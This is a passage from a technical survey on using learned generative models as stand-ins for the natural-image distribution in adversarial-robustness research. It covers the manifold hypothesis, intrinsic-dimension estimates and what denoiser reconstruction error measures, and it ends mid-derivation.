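# Learned generative models as stand-ins for the natural-image distribution in robustness research

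## Why robustness research needs a model of natural images

An image classifier is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when someone alters its input slightly. Many questions about robustness depend on which natural images can occur and how often, but nobody can write down that probability distribution. Researchers therefore often use a learned generative model in its place. Such a model is trained on a large collection of images and can then produce new ones or judge how plausible an image is. Results that rely on the model may not hold for natural images.

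### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to labels. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Each image is then a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions, and all possible images fill a cube with sides of length 1. For an image x, the classifier computes a probability p(c | x) for every class c and returns the most probable class. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly.

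High clean accuracy guarantees very little about how a network classifies nearby points. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r to a correctly classified image x that made the network give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. An approximate search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, usually with a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the changes are known as adversarial perturbations. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them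 correctly classified. Some of the adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate half of the data, so they cannot all be accidents of one training run.

Whether a perturbation δ counts as small depends on how its size is measured, and two measures are common. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all coordinates. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is a maximum norm of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that ordinary image files use for each value. The two norms can rank the same two changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, while changing one coordinate from 0 to 1 gives a Euclidean norm of only 1 but a maximum norm about 32 times the limit.

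The number of coordinates, n, also helps explain why such faint changes work. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every coordinate by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The maximum norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is. With n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the total moves by about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no coordinate moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise has no such effect on average, because its contributions cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and attacks based on this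 idea made several networks err on most test images.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy, the corresponding measure of success, as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the size limit produces a wrong label. Nobody can search the whole region around an image, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where these failed. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. One CIFAR-10 entry classified 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, the highest such figure in the table, but a further attack cut that to 73.10%, and the entry ranks second. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

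On the same leaderboard, an ordinarily trained classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top entry reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. Like nearly all the other entries, it relies on adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images that an attack generates during training. This method usually lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The average drop was 7.9 percentage points across the 41 models at the 8/255 limit for which there was a published figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

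### The manifold hypothesis

An image whose pixel colours are picked at random almost never looks like a natural image. Tekalp (2026), in *Image Modeling*, describes natural images as lying on "a very thin manifold" inside the space of pixel values. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface with any number of dimensions. The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near such a surface, called the image manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. One physical reason to expect this, as *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) points out, is that pictures of one object under changing light and from changing camera positions vary in only a few ways, however many pixels the camera has.

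The hypothesis that data lie near a lower-dimensional manifold can be tested only if "near" is given a number. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) defines it to mean that the average distance from the data to the manifold does not exceed a chosen threshold. Almost any data would meet a large enough threshold, so both the threshold and the manifold's dimension must be fixed for the hypothesis to rule anything out.

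The manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, may also need amending. According to *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), common image datasets fit better with several disconnected manifolds, which may differ in dimension, than with a single one. A more basic objection is that distant parts of a picture may be close to independent, and data whose coordinates vary independently cannot lie near a low-dimensional surface. Small patches do support the hypothesis well, since 3 by 3 patches of natural images concentrate around a two-dimensional surface. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) therefore proposes a description in which each pixel depends on its neighbours and distant pixels are independent of one another. The image manifold remains a useful working assumption, and most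 methods that use a learned stand-in for the image distribution depend on it to some degree.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the manifold only determines where images can lie. The distribution also determines how often each kind of image occurs, and some questions require knowing that.

### Questions that depend on the distribution

An old explanation of adversarial examples is that they lie off the image manifold, where the classifier has had no training. Szegedy and colleagues described low-probability "pockets", and Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifier to a Potemkin village because it works well on naturally occurring data but fails elsewhere. If this explanation is true, defenders might be able to detect adversarial examples by their distance from the manifold, or repair them by moving them back. But neither remedy can be complete if errors also occur among natural images.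 *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) lists several defences that rely on the off-manifold view.

Measuring an image's distance to the nearest stored image does not show whether it is natural. An adversarial example made from a stored photograph is, by construction, very close to that photograph, usually much closer than a new, genuine photograph would be. By this measure, the adversarial example would look more natural than the new photograph. We need to measure the distance to the surface on which natural images lie, including the parts between and beyond the stored images, and that requires a model of the surface.

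A classifier is a poor guide to whether an input is unusual. Its probabilities p(c | x) add up to 1 for every x, including an x that no camera would ever produce. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a classifier assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images still looked like noise to a person, and by one measure the set of such images extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. Confidence in a label is therefore no evidence that the input is a plausible image. The probability density of the image itself, p(x), does bear on plausibility, but an ordinary classifier does not estimate it.

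The distribution also limits how robust any classifier could be. Adversarial training aims to minimise

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where f is the classifier, y the correct label, L a penalty for wrong answers and E the average over the distribution of images and labels. Suppose that a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are so alike that one and the same image lies within 8/255 of both. No classifier can then be robustly right on the two of them. How often this happens is a fact about images and has nothing to do with any particular network.

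Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the models and training sets become. In a small study, they found that human accuracy on attacked images was also about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. Their predicted ceiling depends on generative models as stand-ins for natural images, since they trained classifiers on samples from generators of varying quality and extrapolated to a hypothetical generator with a perfect quality score.

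Researchers use stand-ins in four main ways. They split a perturbation into a part along the generative model's surface and a part perpendicular to it, to see which part misleads the classifier. They search for classifier errors among the images the model can produce, so that every error they find is at least roughly plausible as a picture. They pass an input through the model before classification to try to remove any perturbation, a method called purification. They also sample extra training data from the model, and the top entry on RobustBench used 300 million such synthetic images.

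### Distribution, dataset and model

All four uses involve a true distribution, a dataset and a learned model, which are easy to confuse. For CIFAR-10, the true distribution assigns a probability to every picture the collectors might have gathered by the same procedure. The dataset is the 60,000 pictures they gathered. The learned model is a network trained on part of the dataset. Even the true distribution is narrower than the phrase "natural images" suggests, because it covers only small pictures of ten kinds of object, collected in one way.

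Gilmer and colleagues had to distinguish the MNIST dataset from its underlying distribution when they asked whether a classifier could err on 1% of digits and still keep its errors far from most digits. Labeling 1% of the test images as errors would not have answered this, because a finite set of images has practically no probability under the distribution. They instead cut off a region of pixel space that contained 1% of the training images, then used the test images as a fresh sample to estimate the region's probability. The region contained about 1% of the test images too, and the average Euclidean distance from a digit to the region was 6.59.

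Some work in the neighbouring field of model inversion, where an attacker uses a generator to try to recover a classifier's private training images, also separates the distribution from the model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) distinguishes the "data manifold" from the "generator manifold" and calls the two only "hopefully similar". The generator manifold corresponds to what robustness researchers work with, which is the learned surface, or the set of images that a given decoder or generator can output.

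Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, measure the mismatch between the learned surface and the true manifold with the Hausdorff distance, which is the larger of two distances. The first is the distance from the learned surface to the point of the true manifold farthest from it, and it is large when the model cannot produce some natural images. The second is the distance from the true manifold to the point of the learned surface farthest from it, and it is large when the model produces images that are not natural. With real photographs, the first fault is easier to find, because held-out photographs lie on or near the true manifold and one can check how near the model comes to them. Measuring the second distance would require the true manifold itself.

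More data narrows the gap slowly. Koulakis and Seibold cite a 2012 theorem by Genovese and colleagues on how well any method can recover a smooth d-dimensional manifold from N slightly noisy samples. In the worst case, the Hausdorff error shrinks like N^(−2/(2 + d)), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes 2^((2 + d)/2) times as many samples. If d were 20, close to one estimate for single CIFAR-10 classes, that would be about 2,000 times as many, or some ten million images per class instead of the 5,000 in the training set. Real image manifolds may be easier to recover than the worst case, but we can't confirm this from the photographs alone.

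For this reason, some researchers use data they generate themselves, so that they know its distribution. Gilmer and colleagues used points on two concentric spheres, where the density has a formula, new samples are easy to generate and the right label is always known. Koulakis and Seibold used images of simple shapes that vary only in position, size and rotation, on a grid fine enough to calculate the geometry almost exactly. These datasets serve as controls, since a method that gives wrong answers where the truth is known deserves little trust on photographs. A correct answer on a control is weaker evidence, because photographs may differ from the control in the respect that matters. For the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a given error rate must have errors within a certain average distance of the data. The MNIST region at distance 6.59 shows that no comparably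 tight bound holds for digits, since a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

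## Choosing the kind of model and its latent size

Different robustness studies need different things from a model of natural images. For example, splitting a perturbation into parts requires a surface, while judging how plausible an image is requires a probability. No common kind of model provides everything, so researchers have to choose one that suits their question. If the model uses a short code, they also choose the latent size k, the number of values in the code, which amounts to a guess about the dimension of the image manifold.

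### What each kind of model supplies

An autoencoder has an encoder network f, which compresses an image of n pixel values into a code of k values, and a decoder network g, which rebuilds an image from the code. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖², the squared distance between an image and its reconstruction. Together, they map any input to a point on the learned surface. Training does not determine how often each code should occur, so an autoencoder gives no probabilities, and a random code may decode to an image unlike anything in the training set.

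A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a distribution p(z) over codes z, usually a standard Gaussian. For each image, the encoder outputs a small cloud of codes, q(z | x), instead of a single one. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over codes from the cloud, p(x | z) is the density that the decoder assigns to the original image, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud departs from p(z). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the clouds close to p(z), so that codes drawn from p(z) tend to decode to plausible images. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x). A VAE therefore supplies samples and a bound on the probability as well as a surface and an encoder.

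In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a code of k random values into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator is trained to make it fail. The generator's possible outputs form a surface, and it produces samples quickly, but a GAN has no encoder and doesn't give the probability of an image. To find the point on the surface that best matches a given photograph, researchers have to search over codes, and the search can miss a good match. GANs may also leave out whole kinds of image, because the training mainly penalises images that look fake.

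Autoregressive models have no code. They put the pixel values in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it, so that

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Training maximises the probability of the training images. If each factor is a distribution over the 256 possible pixel values, their product is an exact probability for the whole image. Sampling is slow because a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 successive predictions.

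A diffusion model learns to predict clean images from copies with different amounts of Gaussian noise added. This is equivalent to learning the score, the gradient of the log-density, at each noise level. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. It works with all n pixel values and has no explicit surface. One can calculate an image's probability by adding up contributions from all noise levels, but this is slow, and the result can vary with the method by up to 0.5 bits per dimension, or 1,536 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. A latent diffusion model combines an autoencoder, which supplies the surface, with a diffusion model, which learns the distribution of the codes.

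A normalised energy model gives an image's probability density in one step by outputting the energy, −log p(x). The density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, but nobody can compute that integral directly for a large network. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) solves this approximately by training on noisy images with two objectives. The first matches the energy's gradient with respect to the image to the score, as in a diffusion model. The second matches the energy's derivative with respect to the noise level to another formula, which makes the energies at different noise levels consistent. At the highest noise level, the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, so its normalising constant is known, and the same constant then applies to clean images.

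The second objective is needed because a good score does not guarantee a good density. Guth and colleagues tested this on a mixture of two Gaussians with different widths in 1,000 dimensions, where nearly all the data lie close to one of two spheres, with hardly any in between. The network trained with both objectives got the relative densities of the two spheres right, but a network that learned only the score did not.

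Energy models also make new calculations possible. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) uses one to accept or reject individual sampling steps and to infer what unknown degradation, such as a blur, an image has undergone. But an energy model takes about twice as long to train as the corresponding score network. Energy models also have a serious limitation for work on adversarial examples. Guth and colleagues warn that nothing controls the energy far from the data, so it may be unreliable for detecting unusual inputs.

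If images lie on a thin surface, any model with a density over all n dimensions can also reach high likelihood by finding the surface, even if it gets the frequencies of images along it badly wrong. Suppose a model spreads its probability over a layer of thickness s around a d-dimensional surface. Halving s multiplies the density on the surface by 2^(n − d). With n = 3,072 and d = 20, this adds 3,052 bits to the log-density of every image on the surface, whereas making cat images a thousand times too rare lowers the log-density of each one by only about 10 bits. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure manifold overfitting. Testing on held-out images does not reveal it, because they lie on the same surface.

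Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also proved that regularisation cannot remove the underlying instability. As a model with a density over all n dimensions approaches a distribution on a thin surface, its density must grow without limit at or near the surface and approach zero elsewhere. Diffusion models largely avoid the problem during training because the added noise gives every distribution they learn some thickness in all directions. Autoregressive models of whole-number pixel values also avoid it because a probability, unlike a density, cannot exceed 1.

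| Research question | What the study needs | Suitable models | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of a perturbation lies along the surface? | A surface and an encoder | Autoencoder, VAE | The answer depends on k |
| Does a classifier err on images that the model can produce? | A surface to search | GAN, VAE, latent diffusion model | The surface may contain unnatural images and lack natural ones |
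| Can a model remove a perturbation before classification? | A score | Diffusion model | It may remove natural detail as well |
| Do synthetic images improve a classifier? | Realistic and varied samples | Diffusion model, GAN | Rare kinds of image may be missing |
| How probable is an image? | A probability | Normalised energy model, autoregressive model | Values may be unreliable far from the data |

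### What a latent size assumes

A decoder with latent size k produces images that form a surface of at most k dimensions, because its operations, such as matrix multiplication, cannot increase dimension. Choosing k therefore means assuming that k numbers can describe every natural image accurately enough for the purpose. If k is too small, some real differences between images count as departures from the surface. If k is too large, the surface may extend in directions in which natural images do not vary, and at k = n an autoencoder can copy its input.

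Using a single k also means assuming that it suits every kind of image. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* estimated the dimension of each class in a dataset separately and found that the estimates differed between classes.

Ideally, k would be close to the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the image manifold. A finite set of photographs does not determine d. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), only the set the data come from has an intrinsic dimension, since a sufficiently twisted surface of lower dimension can always pass through the points themselves. Every estimate therefore relies on assumptions about how smooth the manifold is and how densely the photographs cover it.

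Most estimates rely on distances between neighbouring images. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a small radius r of a given point grows like r^d. If Tᵢ is the distance from an image to its i-th nearest neighbour and the method uses q neighbours, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension at that image is

d̂ = [ (1/(q − 1)) · Σ ln(T_q / Tᵢ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over i from 1 to q − 1.

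In high dimensions, the neighbours of a point are all at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms of their distance ratios are small and the estimated dimension is large. The two-nearest-neighbour method uses only the ratio of the second distance to the first, which exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d) in d dimensions. The second neighbour is at least 10% farther away than the first for 83% of points in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions.

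The participation ratio instead uses the variances λⱼ of the data along their principal directions and equals (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ². It is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and n if the variation is equal in all n directions. It measures how widely the data are spread across directions, regardless of whether they lie on a curved surface. For instance, points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2.

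### Estimates for photographs

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied the maximum-likelihood method to the standard datasets, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. Its estimates of intrinsic dimension were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used at 150,528 pixel values per image. All are far smaller than the number of pixel values, and on this evidence a k of a few dozen would seem sufficient.

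Control experiments in the same paper give reason for caution. Pope and colleagues took a GAN that generates images from 128 random values, set some of the values to zero and let the rest vary. The number of free values was therefore an upper limit on the dimension of the images. They estimated the dimension from 10,000 images of one breed of dog. With 20 neighbours, the estimate was 19.0 for 16 free values and 27.9 for 32, but only 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for all 128. The GAN may not make full use of its values, or 10,000 images may be too few to detect a higher dimension.

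In another control, Pope and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 that gave the data a dimension of at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197, almost certainly because there were too few images. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the true dimension is low.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension also vary with the method. On CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained 21 from their own method with five neighbours, and 7, 11 and 96 from three others. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a test on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The pictures vary only in lighting and two camera angles, so their dimension should be 3, but eight estimators gave values from 3.49 to 25.71. On MNIST images of the digit 1, the same estimators gave values from 7.92 to 84.66.

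Estimates of intrinsic dimension that use a diffusion model tend to be higher. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. But these estimates depend on the network as well as the data. *FiGuRO* (2026) explains that a network too simple to fit the distribution makes the estimates too high, and that they also change with the amount of noise.

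### The exponential-misalignment paper

Salvatore and colleagues used dimension estimates to explain why adversarial examples exist. They compared a figure of about 3,060 dimensions for the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class with about 20 for photographs of that class. These two figures come from different methods, but the gap is also large when both come from the same one. The participation ratio gives about 3,060 against about 10, and the two-nearest-neighbour method gives at least 500 against about 20.

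They call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that the network's region for each class fills so much of pixel space that every image lies close enough to enter it with a small perturbation. In a simplified model with ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Across 18 real networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and the most robust network's regions had a participation ratio of about 250.

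The objection is that both sides of the comparison depend heavily on how the points are generated. The search for the network's images started from random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 even without a network. If the search instead started from single-colour images, which vary in only three dimensions, and added no randomness of its own, the final images would form a set of at most three dimensions.

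The figure for natural images is biased the other way, because it describes photographs and not everything a person would recognise. People can still recognise a cat through faint noise, and the set of cat pictures with every possible pattern of faint noise has all 3,072 dimensions.

The paper's controls address only part of this objection, because neither changes the starting points. Salvatore and colleagues checked how the estimates changed with sample size. They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and got about the same dimension for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". We would expect that result if the starting noise largely determined the estimate.

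The comparison of 18 networks is more informative because all the searches started from the same kind of noise, so the noise alone cannot explain why the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to 250. However, the searches had to move much farther to satisfy the robust networks, which would have erased more of the noise. Salvatore and colleagues also started some searches from photographs, but they used those searches only to measure distances and did not estimate the dimension again.

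The 3,060 also cannot be the literal dimension of the network's region. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so any image in the interior of pixel space with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of other such images. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. Networks differ in how widely the images found by the search are spread, which depends on both the region and the search. The paper gives good evidence that ordinary networks confidently accept images very close to random noise, but its dimension figures do not measure how much larger the network's region is than the human one.

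This objection does not affect the estimate of about 20 for photographs, which is the relevant figure for choosing k. But that estimate is a nearest-neighbour estimate, like those of Pope and colleagues, and may be too low for the same reasons.

### Probability and dimension vary between images

Guth and colleagues trained their energy model on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels, so n = 4,096. Among 50,000 test images, the highest probability density under the model was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. The most probable images showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable were full of dense texture. Changing the brightness of an image had little effect, while raising its contrast made it less probable.

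Textured photographs are still common because there are vastly more possible textured images than simple ones. Likewise, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it because so many more sequences have about 600 heads. High density is therefore a poor test of whether an image is typical. A uniform grey square had a higher density than any of the example photographs Guth and colleagues compared it with.

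One also cannot infer how common a kind of image is from its density. Models trained on separate halves of the data gave nearly the same densities, but the remaining difference of about 0.1 decibels per dimension amounts to a factor of about 10^41 over the whole image.

Two papers from late 2026 support the link between simplicity and probability. In one of them, *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) used the density model of Guth and colleagues to compare nine synthetic datasets with real photographs. Two other density models ranked the datasets in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91, so the ranking is not specific to one network. Choi and colleagues also selected images from a common synthetic pool. The effective number of classes was 83 when they kept only the most probable images, compared with 116 when they ignored probability and 128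 when they matched the range of probabilities in real photographs. A filter that discards improbable images would therefore discard much of the natural variety.

*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks ImageNet photographs within each category by a score that combines an image's density with its density given the category, with a parameter ω setting the weighting. Among the hammerhead shark examples, simple compositions ranked highest at low ω, and more complex scenes with features typical of the category ranked highest at high ω. At ω = 32, the lowest-ranked examples included what looks like a great white shark with digitally added sabre teeth, which was not among the lowest at smaller values of ω. Which images count as probable therefore depends on whether the category is taken into account.

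Guth and colleagues also measured how the dimension varies from image to image. They add noise of variance t per pixel to an image x, producing y, and consider the best possible denoiser. Near a flat d-dimensional surface, the denoiser can remove the noise perpendicular to the surface but not the noise along it, so the remaining squared error is about t·d. Dividing the error by t gives an effective dimension:

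d(x, t) = (1/t) · E‖x − x̂(y)‖²,

where x̂(y) is the denoised image and E the average over the noise. The result depends on both the image and the noise level. For noise with standard deviations between about 0.00003 and 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, some images had low-dimensional neighbourhoods and others had nearly all 4,096 dimensions. Simple, probable images had the lower dimensions.

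This conflicts with the idea of one surface of fixed dimension, although the measurements have limits. Rounding pixel values to 256 levels affects the result when the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.003. A real network is also a worse denoiser than the best possible one, which tends to raise the estimate. The disagreement with the figure of about 20 may come partly from scale. A photograph's nearest neighbour in a dataset usually shows a different scene, so methods based on neighbours measure coarse variation, while faint noise reveals fine variation.

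### Consequences for a fixed latent size

An autoencoder with a fixed latent size k uses the same number of values for a bird against a clear sky as for a bed of gravel. For the bird, k may exceed the number of ways the picture can naturally vary. The learned surface may then include unnatural directions, and an adversarial perturbation along one of them would count as on-manifold. For the gravel, k may be far too small, so the model would remove natural changes in texture, which would then count as off-manifold. Both errors can occur in one dataset, and averaging over all the images would hide them.

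No dimension estimate can identify a single correct k if the dimension varies this much. Researchers can repeat an experiment with several values of k and report simple and textured images separately. If the share of a perturbation that counts as off-manifold changes greatly with k, that share reflects the autoencoder more than natural images. Diffusion models have no k, but their users face a similar choice when they set the noise level, because more noise blurs out finer variation in the distribution.

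## What reconstruction error measures

A simple test of whether an input x is natural is to pass it through an autoencoder or a denoiser and measure the reconstruction error ‖x − r(x)‖, where r(x) is the output. The test works if the error is small for photographs and large for everything else. The meaning of the error depends on how the model was trained. For a denoiser, the error is proportional to the steepness of the log-density, and under certain conditions it approximates the distance to the image manifold. For an autoencoder that only learned to copy images through a short code, the error is an upper bound on the distance to the learned surface. Neither error measures how probable an image is.

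### The best possible denoiser

A denoising autoencoder is trained to recover a clean image from a noisy copy. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a clean image y, then adjusts the network to minimise the average squared distance between its output and y. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) worked out what such a network would compute with unlimited data and capacity.

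Many clean images could have led to the same noisy image x, and the network must give a single output for all of them. The output with the smallest average squared error is their mean, so the best denoiser computes a weighted average:

r*(x) = ∫ y p(y) w(x, y) dy / ∫ p(y) w(x, y) dy, with w(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

The average gives more weight to clean images that are common and to those close to x. With more noise, it covers a wider neighbourhood around x.

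To see what happens with little noise, write each clean image as y = x + ε. The weights w make ε behave like Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the average becomes

r*(x) = x + E[p(x + ε) ε] / E[p(x + ε)].

When ε is small, p(x + ε) is approximately p(x) + ∇p(x)·ε. In the numerator, p(x) multiplies the average of ε, which is zero. The term with ∇p(x) multiplies products of two noise values, which average σ² for a coordinate with itself and zero for two different coordinates. The numerator is therefore close to σ²∇p(x), and the denominator is close to p(x). Since ∇p/p equals ∇log p, the result is

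r*(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + o(σ²),

where o(σ²) stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than σ². The residual, r(x) − x, thus estimates the score multiplied by σ². It points towards more probable images, and its length is the reconstruction error.

How small σ must be for this formula to hold varies from one x to another. If images lie on an infinitely thin surface, the formula never applies, because p is then not an ordinary density. An exact version avoids the problem by using p_σ, the density of the noisy images, which is p blurred by the noise. Differentiating log p_σ gives the weighted average again, so for any amount of noise

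r*(x) − x = σ² ∇log p_σ(x).

Alain and Bengio trace the link between denoising and the blurred density to Vincent's 2011 work. They also proved the small-noise formula for a network trained on clean images with an added penalty of σ² times the sum of the squared derivatives of r. They expected other regularised autoencoders to behave similarly, but proved it only for the denoising and penalised networks.

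The formula does not hold for every autoencoder. *Distributional Autoencoders Know the Score* (Leban, 2025) studied a class whose encoder learns to give the same code only to images that are close together. In these autoencoders, the score determines the shape of the sets of images that share a code, but the residual has no such simple relation to the score.

### Why the error is not an energy

According to Alain and Bengio's formula, reconstruction error is proportional to the length of the energy's gradient. A low error therefore means only that the energy is nearly flat at that point, as it would be at either a peak or a trough of probability. Alain and Bengio write that their result "contradicts previous interpretations of reconstruction error as an energy function". Ranzato and colleagues had interpreted it that way in 2008, which would make a low error a sign of high probability.

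A two-dimensional Gaussian shows how far the two readings can differ. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, like a thin strip, and the denoiser learned with σ = 0.1. For a point displaced by u from the centre, in a direction in which the data have standard deviation s, the residual has length

σ²u / (s² + σ²).

A point displaced by 2 along the strip has a reconstruction error of 0.01 × 2 / 1.01, or about 0.02. A point displaced by 0.2 across the strip has an error of 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.0101, or about 0.198, which is ten times as large. The two points are equally probable under the blurred density. Under the original density, the point displaced across the strip is far less probable, because it is 20 standard deviations from the centre, while the other point is two. No single rule for converting errors into probabilities can therefore be correct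 for both densities.

The small-noise formula would give a residual of 20 across the strip, about a hundred times too large, because the strip is thinner than the noise. The choice of σ also determines what the denoiser treats as a departure from the data:

| Noise level σ | Residual for a displacement of 2 along the strip | Residual for a displacement of 0.2 across it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |
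| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

With very little noise, the denoiser hardly changes either point. With σ = 0.1, it removes nearly all the displacement across the strip and barely changes the displacement along it. With σ = 1, it also removes half of the displacement along the strip, although that displacement is ordinary variation in the data.

### Low error where images are rare

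Two separate clusters cause a more serious problem. Take a single dimension with equal clusters centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and again let σ = 0.1. The residual at a point x works out as

r*(x) − x = ½ [tanh(50x) − x].

The residual is zero at the midpoint, x = 0, where the pulls towards the two clusters cancel, and practically zero at the centre of each cluster. But the blurred density is about 36 billion times lower at the midpoint than at the centres. Reconstruction error alone therefore does not separate the least plausible point between the clusters from the most typical data.

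In this example the misleading region is narrow. The error is 0.45 at x = 0.1 and is below 0.05 only within about 0.002 of the midpoint. A random input would almost never fall in that region, but someone searching for inputs with a low error could find it.

Alain and Bengio observed the same effect in a trained network. They generated 10,000 points along a two-dimensional spiral and trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units and σ = 0.01. The residuals were close to zero on the spiral and also halfway between its neighbouring arms, where they switched from pointing at one arm to the next. Alain and Bengio trained the network several times and displayed the two most visually appealing results, so the experiment shows that the effect is real but not how common it is. A network can also reproduce inputs far from the data for reasons unrelated to the score.

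The residual contains little information about how common each cluster is. If one cluster held 90% of the data and the other 10%, the residuals near both centres would be practically the same as before. The zero point would shift by about 0.022 towards the rarer cluster, but nothing else would visibly change. If the clusters were two kinds of photograph, we could not tell from the denoiser's errors on typical examples that one kind was nine times as common.

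In principle, the relative density of two images can still be recovered from residuals. Dividing the residual by σ² gives the score, and integrating the score along a path from one image to the other gives the difference in log-density. But a path between clusters crosses a region with hardly any training data, where small errors in the score accumulate. The total may also depend on the path, because a trained network's residuals need not be the gradient of any function. In the simple network that Alain and Bengio used, the residuals would be a gradient only if the decoder's weights were the transpose of the encoder's, and the network worked much better without that restriction. An energy model avoids the dependence on the path because it outputs the energy itself.

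### When the residual approximates a distance

In the strip example with σ = 0.1, the residual across the strip was 0.198 for a true distance of 0.2. This agreement is an instance of a general result. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expanded the blurred log-density near a smooth d-dimensional manifold in a space of n dimensions:

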